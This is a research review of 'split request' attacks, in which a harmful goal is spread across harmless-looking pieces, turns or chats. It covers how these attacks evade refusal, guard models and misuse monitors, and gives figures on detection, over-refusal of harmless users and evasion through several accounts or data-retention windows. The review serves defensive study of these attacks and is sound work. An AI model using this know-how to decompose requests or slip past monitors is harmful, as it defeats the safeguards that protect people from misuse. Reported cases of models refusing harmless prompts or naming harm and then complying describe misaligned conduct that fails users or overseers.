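Training also affects how much refusal weakens. Graf and colleagues made artificial dialogues by placing related questions before existing ones, then trained an earlier version of Olmo on these dialogues.

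| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Score against its own single-turn answers | Instruction following | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, original data | 30% | 81% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned, with 10,000 dialogues added | 43% | 77% | 61% |
| Preference training, single turns only | 35% | 83% | 68% |
| Preference training, with 20,000 dialogues added | 44% | 83% | 68% |

In preference training, the gains could appear even when dialogues made up less than 5% of the data, and other skills hardly changed. Fine-tuning on dialogues somewhat weakened instruction following and knowledge, which Graf and colleagues attribute to the quality of the model that wrote the answers. More training alone doesn't explain the improvement, because when they compared the fine-tuned models with a fixed set of strong answers, the score rose from 10% to 24% in dialogues but only from 24% to 25% on single questions.

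This makes it plausible that a modest number of dialogues could improve refusal as well, though the two problems may still have different causes. A general loss of skill should also make a model worse at harmful tasks, so it might lower refusal without raising harmful compliance, yet the studies of split requests found that harmful compliance rises. In Fu and colleagues' tests, GPT-oss-20b could also join harmless pieces almost perfectly. Training a model only on harmless dialogues could help separate the two explanations. If the model then refused split requests more often, part of the problem would be a general weakness in conversation, but if only its ordinary answers improved, what it lacked would be specific to safety.

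### From two pieces to six

The best test of the coverage explanation is to train a model to refuse harmful requests split into two pieces, then test it on harmful requests split into six. Any reasonable training should improve refusal of two-piece requests, but the effect on six-piece requests depends on what the model has learned. The table is for a training set that also includes harmless requests split in two, which the model should answer.

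| What the model learned | Harmful, two pieces | Harmful, six pieces | Harmless, six pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| To spot the two-piece pattern | refuses | mostly complies | answers |
| To distrust heavily split input | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| To judge the combined goal | refuses | refuses | answers |

If the first row describes what happens, safety training would have to cover each number of pieces separately. Developers want the result in the last row, and one way to aim for it is to train a model to state the user's intent. Only the harmless requests can distinguish the last row from the second.

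No published experiment appears to test whether a model trained on split requests can handle requests split into more pieces than it saw in training. Hu and colleagues trained and tested on the same range, dialogues of one to ten turns. Their single-question control and Li and colleagues' experiment with 400 requests did go from single-turn training to multi-turn testing, and both showed partial transfer. In the control, fine-tuning alone on single questions produced a gain of 9 points, compared with 29 for dialogues. SafePATH and STAR-1 also made a small model safer on split requests, but greatly increased over-refusal. Going from one piece to several is a different test, though, because a model trained only on explicit requests has never had to combine pieces.

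Fu and colleagues' benchmark could serve as a starting point, with two changes. One would be to keep each request's content the same at every number of pieces, because the inference the benchmark requires gets harder as pieces are added. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) did this for ordinary tasks such as coding and maths. The researchers started with 31 tasks already split into eight pieces and had a language model merge the pieces step by step. This gave 248 versions with one to eight pieces and almost the same wording.

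The other change is to test only requests that have a valid version at every number of pieces. When Fu and colleagues tried different models for preparing the benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash produced valid versions of 72% of requests for the simplest structure, 96% for chains and 90% for those with a missing link. Some of the failures may have been refusals. If the most obviously harmful requests drop out at one number of pieces but not at another, the remaining requests will look more harmful in one set than in the other, and refusal rates will differ even if the number of pieces has no effect.

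A model could also learn by accident to treat length as a sign of harm. If the harmful training dialogues are longer than the harmless ones, a model that refuses long dialogues will appear to recognise harm. *ShallowDefend* (2026) guards against this by matching harmless dialogues to harmful ones in form and number of turns. It also reserves some types of multi-turn attack for testing and includes two sets of prompts for measuring over-refusal. The same precautions would suit a test that splits requests into two to six pieces.

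Adding examples to cover every number of pieces could make a model refuse more harmless requests. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* cites earlier work in which a small amount of safety data made models much safer, but more than about 2,000 examples increased over-refusal. Its own set has 2,400 examples and includes harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. Separate examples for two, three, four and more pieces, in text, images and dialogues, would soon exceed that number, and each kind would need harmless counterparts.

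## What does each explanation predict about defences?

Diluted attention, a weak internal signal of harm and a gap in safety training could each make a model help with a split request, but they call for different fixes. The table lists each explanation's predictions for seven changes to the input, the model or its training. A "gain" means the model gives full harmful help on fewer split requests.

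| Change | Diluted attention | Weak representation | Gap in safety training | Tested on split requests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the filler | large gain | little effect | little effect | Yes: average safety ratio 42% → 56% |
| Put the pieces side by side | little effect if length stays the same | gain, if the model then joins them more easily | gain, if the input then looks more like an explicit request | Yes: 68% → 86% in GPT-oss-120b, 72% → 74% in GPT-oss-20b |
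| Sharpen attention | gain in long inputs, if the right tokens benefit | little effect | little effect | No: Chen, Wu and Hu tested it on whole passages |
| Write out the combined goal before answering | gain in long inputs, if the model can still find the pieces | gain | gain | Partly: in conversations, as part of larger methods |
| Allow more reasoning | gain in long inputs, on the same condition | gain | gain | Yes: 12% → 63% in GPT-oss-120b at 64,000 tokens |
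| Read a probe before the answer | finds harm in short inputs, less in long ones | finds little harm | can find harm even when the model complies | Partly: Das and Fioretto trained and tested a probe on split questions |
| Train on split examples | gain that fades as filler grows | gain, if training strengthens the signal | large gain | Partly: on dialogues, where one model's pass rate rose from 13% to 56% |

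Each column lists what would follow if its explanation were the only cause. In a real model the causes can overlap. For example, a gap in training may be why the signal of harm is weak.

### Results that separate the explanations

Removing filler is the clearest test of dilution. If refusals don't increase, that is good evidence against dilution, but an increase isn't conclusive, because long inputs may also be rare in safety training and shortening them could help for that reason. Dilution can't explain the many failures that Fu and colleagues found in inputs without filler.

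Putting the pieces side by side separates the explanations less clearly. GPT-oss-120b's gain of 18 points doesn't fit simple dilution but is consistent with both other explanations. Neither of those explains why GPT-oss-20b gained almost nothing.

A probe can help distinguish weak representation from a training gap. If it detects the harm in the activations just before the model complies, the model represented the harm but did not refuse. That counts against weak representation and fits a training gap, since the model may never have learned to refuse based on that signal in this kind of input. If the probe detects nothing, either explanation could be right.

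Suppose researchers set a probe to flag 5% of harmless split requests, and it flags 60% of the harmful ones that the model helped with. Some of those flags would be chance. If *p* is the share that really carries a signal, and the probe flags all of that share and 5% of the rest, then

*p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*) = 0.60

which gives *p* = 58%. Weak representation could then explain at most 42% of the failures. If the probe flagged only 7%, *p* would be about 2%.

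Training on split examples should help if such examples were missing from earlier training, but it could also help by strengthening the model's representation of the combined goal. An improvement therefore wouldn't by itself show which explanation is right. Researchers would need to compare the same probe's readings of the harm signal before and after training. If the signal was already strong and only the refusals changed, the original problem was that the model didn't act on it.

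### Why restating the goal doesn't identify the cause

Suppose a model reads scattered facts about motors and sensors and writes, "This person wants to build a line-following robot." For a harmful split request, a sentence like that turns an implied goal into an explicit one, just before the model answers. All three explanations predict that this should help:

- If the harm was weakly represented, the explicit sentence should produce a stronger signal than the separate pieces did.
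- If safety training covered only explicit requests, the model now has one in front of it.
- If filler had diluted attention, the new sentence should attract more attention than the pieces.

The last prediction depends on how high the new sentence's attention scores are. In the earlier softmax example, 50 harmful tokens with a score advantage of 4 got 8% of the attention among 32,000 filler tokens. Adding a 20-token restatement with the same advantage raises the harmful share only to 11%. If the restatement instead has an advantage of 8 because it states the goal directly, the share rises to 66%.

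Writing out the goal can therefore be a good defence while giving researchers almost no information about why refusal failed. They could learn a little more by testing the defence on inputs without filler, where the dilution explanation predicts no gain. To separate the other two explanations, they would still need to know whether the activations held a signal of harm before the model restated the goal.

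Failures are more informative. If a model correctly describes a harmful goal and then helps with it, the model probably didn't fail because the pieces were hard to find or join.

Fu and colleagues tested something close to this defence. They added a safety reminder to the system prompt that told the model to consider harm but didn't require it to state the goal. With four pieces in 64,000 tokens, the reminder raised GPT-oss-20b's safety ratio from 40% to 95% and GPT-4.1's from 13% to 67%. The filler was still there, so attention can't have been too diluted for the models to find the pieces. The reminder could have strengthened a weak signal, or it could have prompted a judgement that training hadn't taught the models to make on their own. The result fits both explanations equally well, as does the effect of the moderator that Zhu and colleagues used in conversations.

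### Training a model to state the intent first

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained three models to describe the intent behind a request before answering it. They started with 100 disguised harmful requests from an existing dataset. They gave each one, along with its plain version, to a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which described what the user really wanted and then wrote a safe answer. They also included five harmless examples for each harmful one (ten for GPT-4.1-mini), again with descriptions of the intent. The descriptions don't label requests as safe or harmful, because a wrong label could cause a needless refusal.

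The table shows how often PAIR, an automated method that keeps rewording a request, drew a harmful answer to 100 test requests.

| Model | No defence | Prompt asking for the intent | Intent-first training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98% | 60% | 40% |

Training cut the success rate of another automated attack from 90% to 7% for Llama, from 99% to 49% for Qwen and from 63% to 0% for GPT-4.1-mini. These figures leave out partial help, because an answer counted as a success only if the judge scored it 10 out of 10 for harm. GPT-4.1-mini's answers to PAIR still scored an average of 6.5 after training.

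The training impaired harmless use only slightly. The trained versions of Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refused fewer of the safe XSTest prompts than the originals did, although Yeo and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, which can miss some. The models' scores on three reasoning tests changed by −4.8 to +1.9 points.

It is less clear how much of the protection comes from stating the intent. Yeo and colleagues compared their method with ordinary safety training that contained plain harmful requests but no disguised ones, so their method may have done better partly because its examples resembled the attacks. Stating the intent evidently isn't enough by itself, because a version of Llama that learned to do so only from harmless examples remained highly vulnerable, while 60 harmful examples were enough for strong protection.

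Still, the descriptions themselves provide some of the protection. When Yeo and colleagues gave the trained models' descriptions to the original models as extra context, PAIR's previously successful prompts almost always failed against GPT-4.1-mini and failed more often against Llama than they had without the descriptions. The descriptions had much less effect on Qwen. A description doesn't guarantee a refusal. After further training on harmful requests with compliant answers, a model that was only prompted to state the intent could name the harm correctly and then comply.

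The attacks on these models used a single prompt, tampered with the model's training or altered its activations as it ran. None split a goal into pieces. The study therefore shows that models can learn to recognise a disguised request, which is a different task from joining facts that are harmless by themselves.

### Stating the intent at every turn of a conversation

Two later studies come closer to testing split requests because they use conversations, some of which spread a goal over harmless-looking turns. Many of the conversations also escalate or add a misleading story, so the studies don't isolate the effect of splitting.

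In *ShallowDefend*, the model writes a line about the user's intent, then a line committing it to comply or refuse, and then its answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the model if its decision at the final turn matches whether the conversation is known to be harmful or harmless. The table shows the share of safe answers in five sets of multi-turn attacks, and the share of harmless prompts refused in two over-refusal tests, XSTest and XSB.

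| Version | Llama 3.1 8B: safe answers | Llama: harmless prompts refused (XSTest / XSB) | Qwen3 8B: safe answers | Qwen3: harmless prompts refused (XSTest / XSB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 10% / 30% | 46% | 7% / 16% |
| Prompt asking for intent and decision | 66% | 8% / 34% | 72% | 15% / 38% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations | 76% | 14% / 46% | 60% | 18% / 41% |
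| Training to state intent and decision | 90% | 20% / 54% | 93% | 26% / 57% |

Training made both models much safer, but it also greatly increased over-refusal. Both trained models refused more than half of the harmless prompts in XSB, so some of the extra safety probably comes from refusing more requests of every kind. Conversations written by human attackers were also harder to resist than the rest, and Llama gave safe answers to only 58.5% of them after training.

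The study also removed each line in turn. Without the decision, Llama still described the intent but became less safe on every test, and against human attackers it was less safe than the original model. Removing the description of intent reduced safety much less but made Llama refuse more harmless prompts. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the explicit decision, while describing the intent seems to help mainly with telling harmful and harmless requests apart. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can notice harm and comply anyway.

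*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Li and colleagues' training method of the same name, trains a model to review the conversation so far before each answer. The model looks for signs of manipulation, makes the case for a harmless intent and for a harmful one, and scores how plausible each is. It then answers fully, answers cautiously or declines. The training data include 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects.

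Across seven kinds of multi-turn attack, this training cut the success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 75% to 14.5%. The trained model complied fully with 93% of harmless prompts, the same share as before training. A simple safety reminder cut the attack success rate only to 44% and lowered compliance with harmless prompts to 61%. The trained model also resisted two kinds of attack that it hadn't been trained on; these succeeded about 20% of the time.

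These results suggest that a model can infer intent without becoming much more suspicious. But the harmless prompts were all single messages, so they don't test how the model treats a harmless conversation that gradually approaches a sensitive subject. The defence also tends to act late. In the attack conversations, the model answered fully in 97% of first turns and declined in 76% of seventh turns.

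### Guard models that learn to describe intent

A guard model can also infer the goal, leaving the answering model unchanged. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) collected 1,724 human descriptions of intent for 1,275 prompts that were hard for an automated classifier to judge. Annotators wrote one sentence about what the user wanted and labelled the prompt safe or harmful.

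The most controlled comparison used two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, both trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning, the user's intent and a label. One was rewarded only for the correct label, and the other was also rewarded for matching the human description of the intent. Averaged over five tests, the first had an F1 score of 0.818 and the second 0.836, compared with 0.749 for the original model and 0.809 for the best of six existing guards.

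Most of the improvement therefore came with the label reward and a format that already included the intent. Rewarding an accurate description added 0.018, and the 95% intervals of the two versions overlap slightly. The extra reward raised the score on three tests and lowered it on two. The XSTest score rose from 0.904 to 0.958, which suggests better judgement of harmless prompts with alarming words. But the F1 score combines missed harm and false alarms, so it doesn't measure over-refusal alone.

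Ferrao and colleagues tested only single prompts and left conversations to future work. Their guard could infer the combined goal of a split request only if the system gave it all the pieces together.

### Wrong guesses and misplaced suspicion

A model that states the user's goal can get it wrong. In one of Yeo and colleagues' examples, a user asked how to "smash" an exam, meaning do well in it, and a model prompted to state the intent misread this as a request for help cheating. The opposite mistake is also common. In two of Ferrao and colleagues' test sets, about two thirds of the errors made by a basic intent-trained guard were harmful prompts labelled safe, often because the guard had accepted the prompt's cover story.

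A guard can describe a prompt's intent correctly and still label the prompt wrongly. In some cases, the basic guard and the one trained by reinforcement learning described a harmless intent in nearly the same words, but the basic guard labelled the prompt harmful, apparently because it contained alarming words.

People find these judgements difficult too. Ferrao and colleagues' annotators agreed on harmfulness with a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The prompts were deliberately hard, but split requests may be even harder to judge because the user never states a goal.

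Harmless users will sometimes ask questions that look suspicious together. Someone moving house might ask how a burglar alarm behaves in a power cut, how to free a jammed window and when a street is quietest for a removal van. A model told to look for a combined goal could easily misclassify these questions as planning for a burglary.

Mistakenly refusing harmless conversations matters a lot when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and a model refuses 90 of the harmful ones and 2% of the rest. It refuses 1,998 harmless conversations, and only about 4% of its refusals are correct.

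A model could reduce the damage by asking the user to explain. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) describes a test of this. The test starts with a request that looks harmful and compares users who clarify a harmless purpose with users who only push back or rephrase. But a dishonest user can give the same explanation as an honest one. A partial answer without operational detail may often be better than a full answer or a refusal, because it depends less on guessing the user's purpose correctly.

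### The cost of inferring a goal

Writing out an analysis takes time and computation, and a defence has to do this for every user because harmful requests can't be identified beforehand. Miah and colleagues' model wrote an average of 251 extra tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 521 in attacks. Ten harmless turns would therefore add about 2,500 tokens that contribute nothing to the answers. Ferrao and colleagues' best guard took 25.3 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 4.7 for a basic version that wrote only the intent and a label.

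*DT-Guard* (2026) trains a guard on written reasoning but has it output only safety labels in use, which saves time. When a request is split, the guard therefore has to join the pieces internally, without writing out the goal they add up to.

Another option is to let the defence react one turn late. *THRD* (2026) proposes a defence that needs no extra training and infers intent from the whole conversation. If an answer gives partial help towards a harmful goal, the system raises the risk score for the next turn instead of holding the answer back for a second check. This avoids generating and filtering every answer before the user sees it, but the answer that raised the score still gets through. How much that matters depends on how many more pieces the user needs.

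## What can be done when no single conversation holds the whole request?

Most of the defences described so far need all the pieces in front of the model or the guard at once, so they can't help when someone asks for each piece in a separate chat. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) takes an example from an OpenAI threat report about people who used language models at every stage of applying for jobs under false identities. A request for a cover letter looks the same whether or not the applicant is real, and a model that refused such requests would turn away many honest job seekers.

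### How often models refuse the pieces

Liao and colleagues measured how little refusal helps when no single conversation holds the whole request. They started with 600 harmful goals, had a language model turn each into five neutrally worded questions, and put each question separately to eight models. The table shows how a judge model sorted the 24,000 answers and lists four of the eight models individually.

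| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal | No refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5% | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 19% | 79% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| All eight models | 3% | 7% | 90% |

If refusals were independent, a 3% refusal rate would mean that about 15% of goals had at least one of their five questions fully refused. The model would usually still answer the other four. According to Liao and colleagues, partial refusals don't help much either, because the fragments the model gives can still be useful once someone combines them.

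Refusal was more effective in Brown and colleagues' tests. They built 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refuse and weak models get wrong, then split them into pieces. GPT-5 answered 1% of the whole questions and 48% of the pieces, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 3% and 42%. Both models therefore declined more than half of the pieces. But biology is an especially sensitive field, and a small model wrote the pieces, which may have left more warning signs in them. How well refusal works evidently depends on how neutral the pieces are. Honest users also ask the same neutral questions, so refusing more of them would directly deny those users help.

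### Why judging messages one at a time can't be enough

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave a general argument for this limit. Suppose that a filter allows some texts and blocks others. A harmful text *w* can often be written as

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ)

where each *e* is a harmless part and *S* is the way of joining them. If the user gets each part in a separate chat, the filter only ever judges the parts. It can prevent *w* only by blocking at least one of them, and then it blocks that part for everybody. To stop people from building the line-following robot, for instance, a filter might have to block questions about motor torque, including those from people repairing electric bicycles. A more accurate filter wouldn't help, because what it lacks is the context.

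Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge a practical limit to the argument, which is that the user has to know *S* and which parts to ask for. The letters of the alphabet are harmless parts of every harmful text, but a model that supplies them has contributed nothing. So the result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that every possible combination is a real danger. A provider could restore the guarantee by allowing only approved inputs and outputs and checking every combination of them, but the model would then be little more than a lookup table. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, by controlling who can get what and monitoring users.

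A follow-up by some of the same researchers estimates what a guarantee would cost. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much a set of answers helps someone who wants to know a forbidden fact:

leakage = *p*(after) × ln(*p*(after) / *p*(before))

where *p* is the probability that the person gives to the correct answer. Going from 10% to 90% is a leakage of 1.98. Going from 0.1% to 0.9% is also a ninefold increase, but the leakage is only 0.02, because the person still doesn't know the answer.

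If a safeguard keeps the expected leakage of any single answer below *ε*, the total over *k* separate chats is at most *kε* plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. If that term is zero and the provider wants a total of at most 1 over 20 chats, each answer may leak 0.05. The provider can ensure this by withholding answers at random. If the most revealing question would leak 0.5, the model can answer only one time in ten (0.05/0.5), and honest users who meet this safeguard also get an answer one time in ten. Glukhov and colleagues prove that other safeguards of this kind also limit usefulness, though how much depends on how far honest and harmful users want the same knowledge. A provider that can link the chats need not accept this loss of usefulness on every message.

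### Does the risk grow with the number of pieces?

Liao and colleagues also prove a bound on the risk from combined answers. Their deployed risk *R* is the probability that a model's answers, once combined, amount to forbidden content. The reference risk *R*\* is the same probability if the answers came from the ideal distribution that training tries to match. For *k* pieces, each with excess loss *D* (how far the model's answers to such questions still are from that ideal),

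|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √(*kD*/2)

With *k* = 5 and *D* = 0.02, the right-hand side is √0.05, or about 0.22. If the reference risk were 60%, the deployed risk would be between 38% and 82%.

The limit is 0.45 with 20 pieces and 1 with 100 pieces. A limit of 1 rules nothing out, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. As *k* grows, the bound loosens and the reference risk becomes a poorer guide to the deployed risk. The looser bound doesn't imply that more pieces bring more risk. The reference risk may itself rise or fall with the number of pieces, which the theorem doesn't cover.

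The bound suggests that as a model gets better at answering ordinary questions, its risk will come closer to the reference risk, whether that is high or low. Refusal training deliberately moves a model away from the reference, so for a model that refuses many pieces, *D* could be large and the bound would be uninformative.

The experimental evidence for this idea is mixed. Liao and colleagues trained small models on text that contained the supporting facts for 100 how-to instructions but not the instructions themselves. Wider models gave the missing instructions a higher probability. Wider models could simply be better at predicting all text, so the team added a control set of 100 other instructions. But they put the supporting facts for those in the training text too, so the wider models' growing advantage on the first set can't be due to the facts. A control set without supporting facts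 would have been more useful.

The test on existing models is easier to interpret. It kept the questions and the method of combining the answers fixed, and a panel of four judge models generally found the combined answers from larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models more useful for the harmful goal than those from smaller ones. No human experts checked these judgements, and some pairs of judges agreed poorly. Still, the result is unsurprising, since better answers to ordinary questions should also combine into something better.

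### What a monitor gains by pooling messages

Pooled monitoring means judging many messages together instead of one at a time. Suppose that a monitor gives every message a suspicion score, that the scores of harmless messages vary with a standard deviation of 1, and that a message serving a harmful goal scores half a standard deviation higher on average. If the monitor adds up the scores of *n* such messages, the total rises by 0.5*n*, but its random variation grows only by √*n*. Measured in standard deviations, the shift is

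0.5*n* / √*n* = 0.5√*n*

A false alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average.

| What the monitor adds up | Shift, in standard deviations | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One related message | 0.50 | 3% |
| Twenty related messages | 2.24 | 46% |
| Twenty related messages among 180 unrelated ones | 0.71 | 5% |

Pooling a user's related messages raises detection from 3% to 46%, but nearly all of the gain disappears if the monitor pools everything the user has written, so it has to find the related messages first.

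The 46% figure also holds only if a user's scores vary independently. They probably don't, since a chemist's questions, for example, may all look slightly suspicious. If the scores of any two messages from the same user have a correlation of just 0.1, and the threshold is reset to keep false alarms at 1%, the monitor catches only 16%. It would also tend to flag the same innocent users each time.

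As with refusals, most alarms would be false because misuse is rare. If one user in 10,000 is a misuser, a monitor applied to a million users would flag 46 of the 100 misusers and about 10,000 innocent people, or roughly 200 innocent people for each misuser. An alarm might justify a closer look at a user, but it would hardly justify an automatic ban.

### Finding the messages that belong together

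The simplest method is to keep a user's most recent messages, but earlier pieces of the request drop out as new messages arrive. Brown and colleagues instead keep the 30 messages that a guard model scored as most suspicious, however old they are, and give them to a second model that judges the user.

The results are given as AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. On single pieces, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60. Training it on examples of such pieces raised its score to 0.76, and adding the 30 stored messages raised it only to 0.79. Llama 3 70B gained more from the stored messages, improving from 0.71 to 0.86, which suggests that the ability to connect messages matters more here than training on single ones.

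The test was demanding in one respect, because the harmless messages were pieces of other questions from the same technical fields, which might be harder to separate from harmful pieces than everyday chat would be. However, the users were simulated, with 10 to 400 messages drawn at random from a pool. As harmless messages made up more of a harmful user's history, false alarms rose for every classifier. This affected checks that used stored messages much less than single-message checks, but it still affected them.

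The pooling example shows the limits of choosing messages by suspicion alone. If a monitor keeps the 20 highest-scoring of the 200 messages, on average only about four of them will be related ones, compared with two if it picked 20 at random. The gain is small because each related message looks only slightly suspicious.

Liao and colleagues instead search for questions that share a goal. They trained a small text encoder, with 22 million parameters, to place such questions close together even when their subjects differ. For each new question, the system retrieves the nearest earlier ones from a bank, and a guard model judges them all together. The next table gives results for one guard, Llama 3.1 8B, on questions that another model had reworded. The last column gives its results when the retrieved questions are replaced with ones chosen at random from those that actually share the goal.

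| Earlier questions retrieved | Harmful questions caught | Share of flags that were correct | Caught with questions known to share the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 93% | 47% |
| 3 | 66% | 93% | 65% |
| 5 | 77% | 91% | 78% |

Retrieval did about as well as perfect knowledge of which questions belonged together. Using a larger guard, Qwen3-14B, did not help. It caught only 59% with five retrieved questions, although a larger share of its flags were correct. The main comparison does not include a guard that sees only the new question, so it shows how much additional history helps but not how much having any history helps.

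If half of the test questions were harmful and 91% of the guard's flags were correct, the guard would have wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless questions. That rate would be far too high for everyday traffic.

Finding the right questions was also harder in a more realistic bank. When Liao and colleagues hid the test questions among 50,000 real user queries, the closest match still shared the test question's goal 96% of the time. Adding five similar-looking questions with different goals for each test question lowered this to 77%. Questions on neighbouring subjects were therefore a bigger problem than unrelated traffic, and a provider would have plenty of them. In the hardest version of the test, the five encoders they compared ranked a correct match first for 88% to 96% of harmless questions but only 51% to 62% of harmful ones, which matter most.

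### Monitors that read a whole conversation

A monitor's task is easier when all the pieces are in one conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, from October 2026, tests 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 records of agents at work, including 582 in which the agent carries out a harmful task given in pieces. The table shows three of these set-ups, all using Gemma 4 26B, with a false alarm rate of at most 10%.

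| What the monitor reads | AUC | Harmful runs flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole history, judging the tasks together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Suspicious extracts from the history | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

History clearly helps the monitors detect harm, but they also do far better with the current message alone than was possible with single pieces in Brown and colleagues' tests. These monitors read what the agent does as well as what the user asks, and by the end of each run the agent has done something plainly harmful. We can learn little from these figures about a user who asks harmless questions in separate chats and does the harmful part alone.

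The last column is less encouraging. The harm window runs from the agent's first harmful step to the moment it achieves the goal. Nearly all the flags outside the window came before it, often at preparatory steps. An early flag is useful if it sends the conversation to a reviewer, but disruptive if it stops the agent before anything harmful has happened. The column's percentages are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same data. Setting them on separate data lowered the scores by about 12 points on average.

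Monitors also had trouble recognising refusals. The researchers made copies of the harmful runs in which the agent declined at the first harmful step. On most models, monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. A single model wrote every run and simulated every tool, so results on real traffic may differ.

Reading long conversations takes a lot of compute, and *Defensive M2S* (January 2026) tests a way to reduce it. It trains guard models on a list of the user's messages without the assistant's replies, which cuts an average conversation from about 3,200 tokens to 173. With the messages in a bulleted list, Qwen3Guard caught 94% of attacks, up from 55% with full conversations.

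But the study tried three guards with three list formats, and in the other eight combinations the guard caught fewer attacks than it did with full conversations. Llama Guard 3 fell from 75% to between 17% and 25%. Qwen3Guard caught only 34% when the list had numbers instead of bullets, which suggests that it had learned something about the format as well as the content. The study gives no false alarm rate for the main test, so the guard could have reached 94% partly by flagging almost everything. Each test also covered a single conversation, and nobody appears to have tried the method on a user's history over many chats.

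### Do monitors catch what refusal misses?

A monitor adds little if it catches only the requests the model would have refused anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this with 647 harmful requests, each worded bluntly, directly and indirectly. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne set seven monitors to flag 1% of ordinary messages. For all three wordings, each monitor caught a larger share of refused requests than of answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4.

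Karne's requests were whole, so this is evidence about wording rather than splitting. But the pieces of a split request are usually even less explicit, so a monitor that depends on explicit wording should miss them too. The finding also affects how to read other results in this area, because a monitor can have a high detection rate across all harmful messages even when most of those it misses get an answer.

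Adding a second monitor could help a lot if the two monitors made independent mistakes. In the pooling example, a second check that cleared 99% of innocent users and kept flagging 80% of misusers would then cut false alarms from about 200 per misuser to about three. Karne's monitors did not make independent mistakes. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer wording, and the best single monitor missed 153 of these. Flagging whatever either of two monitors flagged reduced the misses to 108 but raised false alarms to 1.8%. One monitor alone missed 116 at that same false-alarm rate, so adding the second caught only eight more.

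Retraining worked better. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests, each in all three wordings. On held-out requests, its detection of indirect requests that the model answers rose from 24% to 98%, but it also began to flag 16% of harmless messages in indirect wording. Adding harmless messages in all three wordings to the training data cut this to about 1% and left detection at 89%. For split requests, the equivalent would be to train a monitor on both harmful and harmless sets of related messages, so that it doesn't learn to flag messages just because they are related.

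### Privacy and several accounts

A provider has to store chats in order to link them. Liao and colleagues offer their method as a way to select cases for review, not as a complete defence, and list consent, retention, access and auditing as unsolved problems. Brown and colleagues reduce the amount of stored data by keeping only the 30 messages per user that look most suspicious. But for an innocent user, those may well be the most private ones, such as messages about an illness or a crime the user suffered.

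Deleting old messages protects privacy but weakens detection. If the twenty related messages in the pooling example come at a steady pace over 100 days and the provider keeps each message for 30 days, the monitor can pool only six of them at a time. Its chance of catching the user in any one check falls from 46% with all twenty messages to 14% with six.

Spreading the messages across several accounts has a similar effect. If the same messages are split evenly across four accounts, the monitor has only an 11% chance of flagging each account and a 38% chance of flagging at least one. Even then, any unflagged accounts can stay in use unless the provider can tell that the accounts belong together. Brown and colleagues note that opening accounts takes time and money, and that switching between them can itself look unusual. They suggest that providers could make throwaway accounts harder to get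 by checking identity or payment details, much as banks do. These checks would also burden the many people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Searching across all users instead of within each account would avoid the need to know who owns which account, but it would also bring in other people's messages. One person's question about door locks and a stranger's about holiday dates could be grouped together and look like a plan. Liao and colleagues warn that their method may block innocent users in this way. Anthropic's Clio, a privacy-preserving system, groups conversations from many users to find coordinated abuse, but according to Brown and colleagues, its developers have published no detection rates.

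No provider can see the questions that a user takes to another company's model or to one running on the user's own computer. Brown and colleagues' results suggest that this gap will matter more as open models improve. Qwen3-235B, an open model, got 73% of their biology questions right both by itself and with GPT-5's answers to the pieces, so even perfect monitoring of GPT-5 would not have lowered its score.
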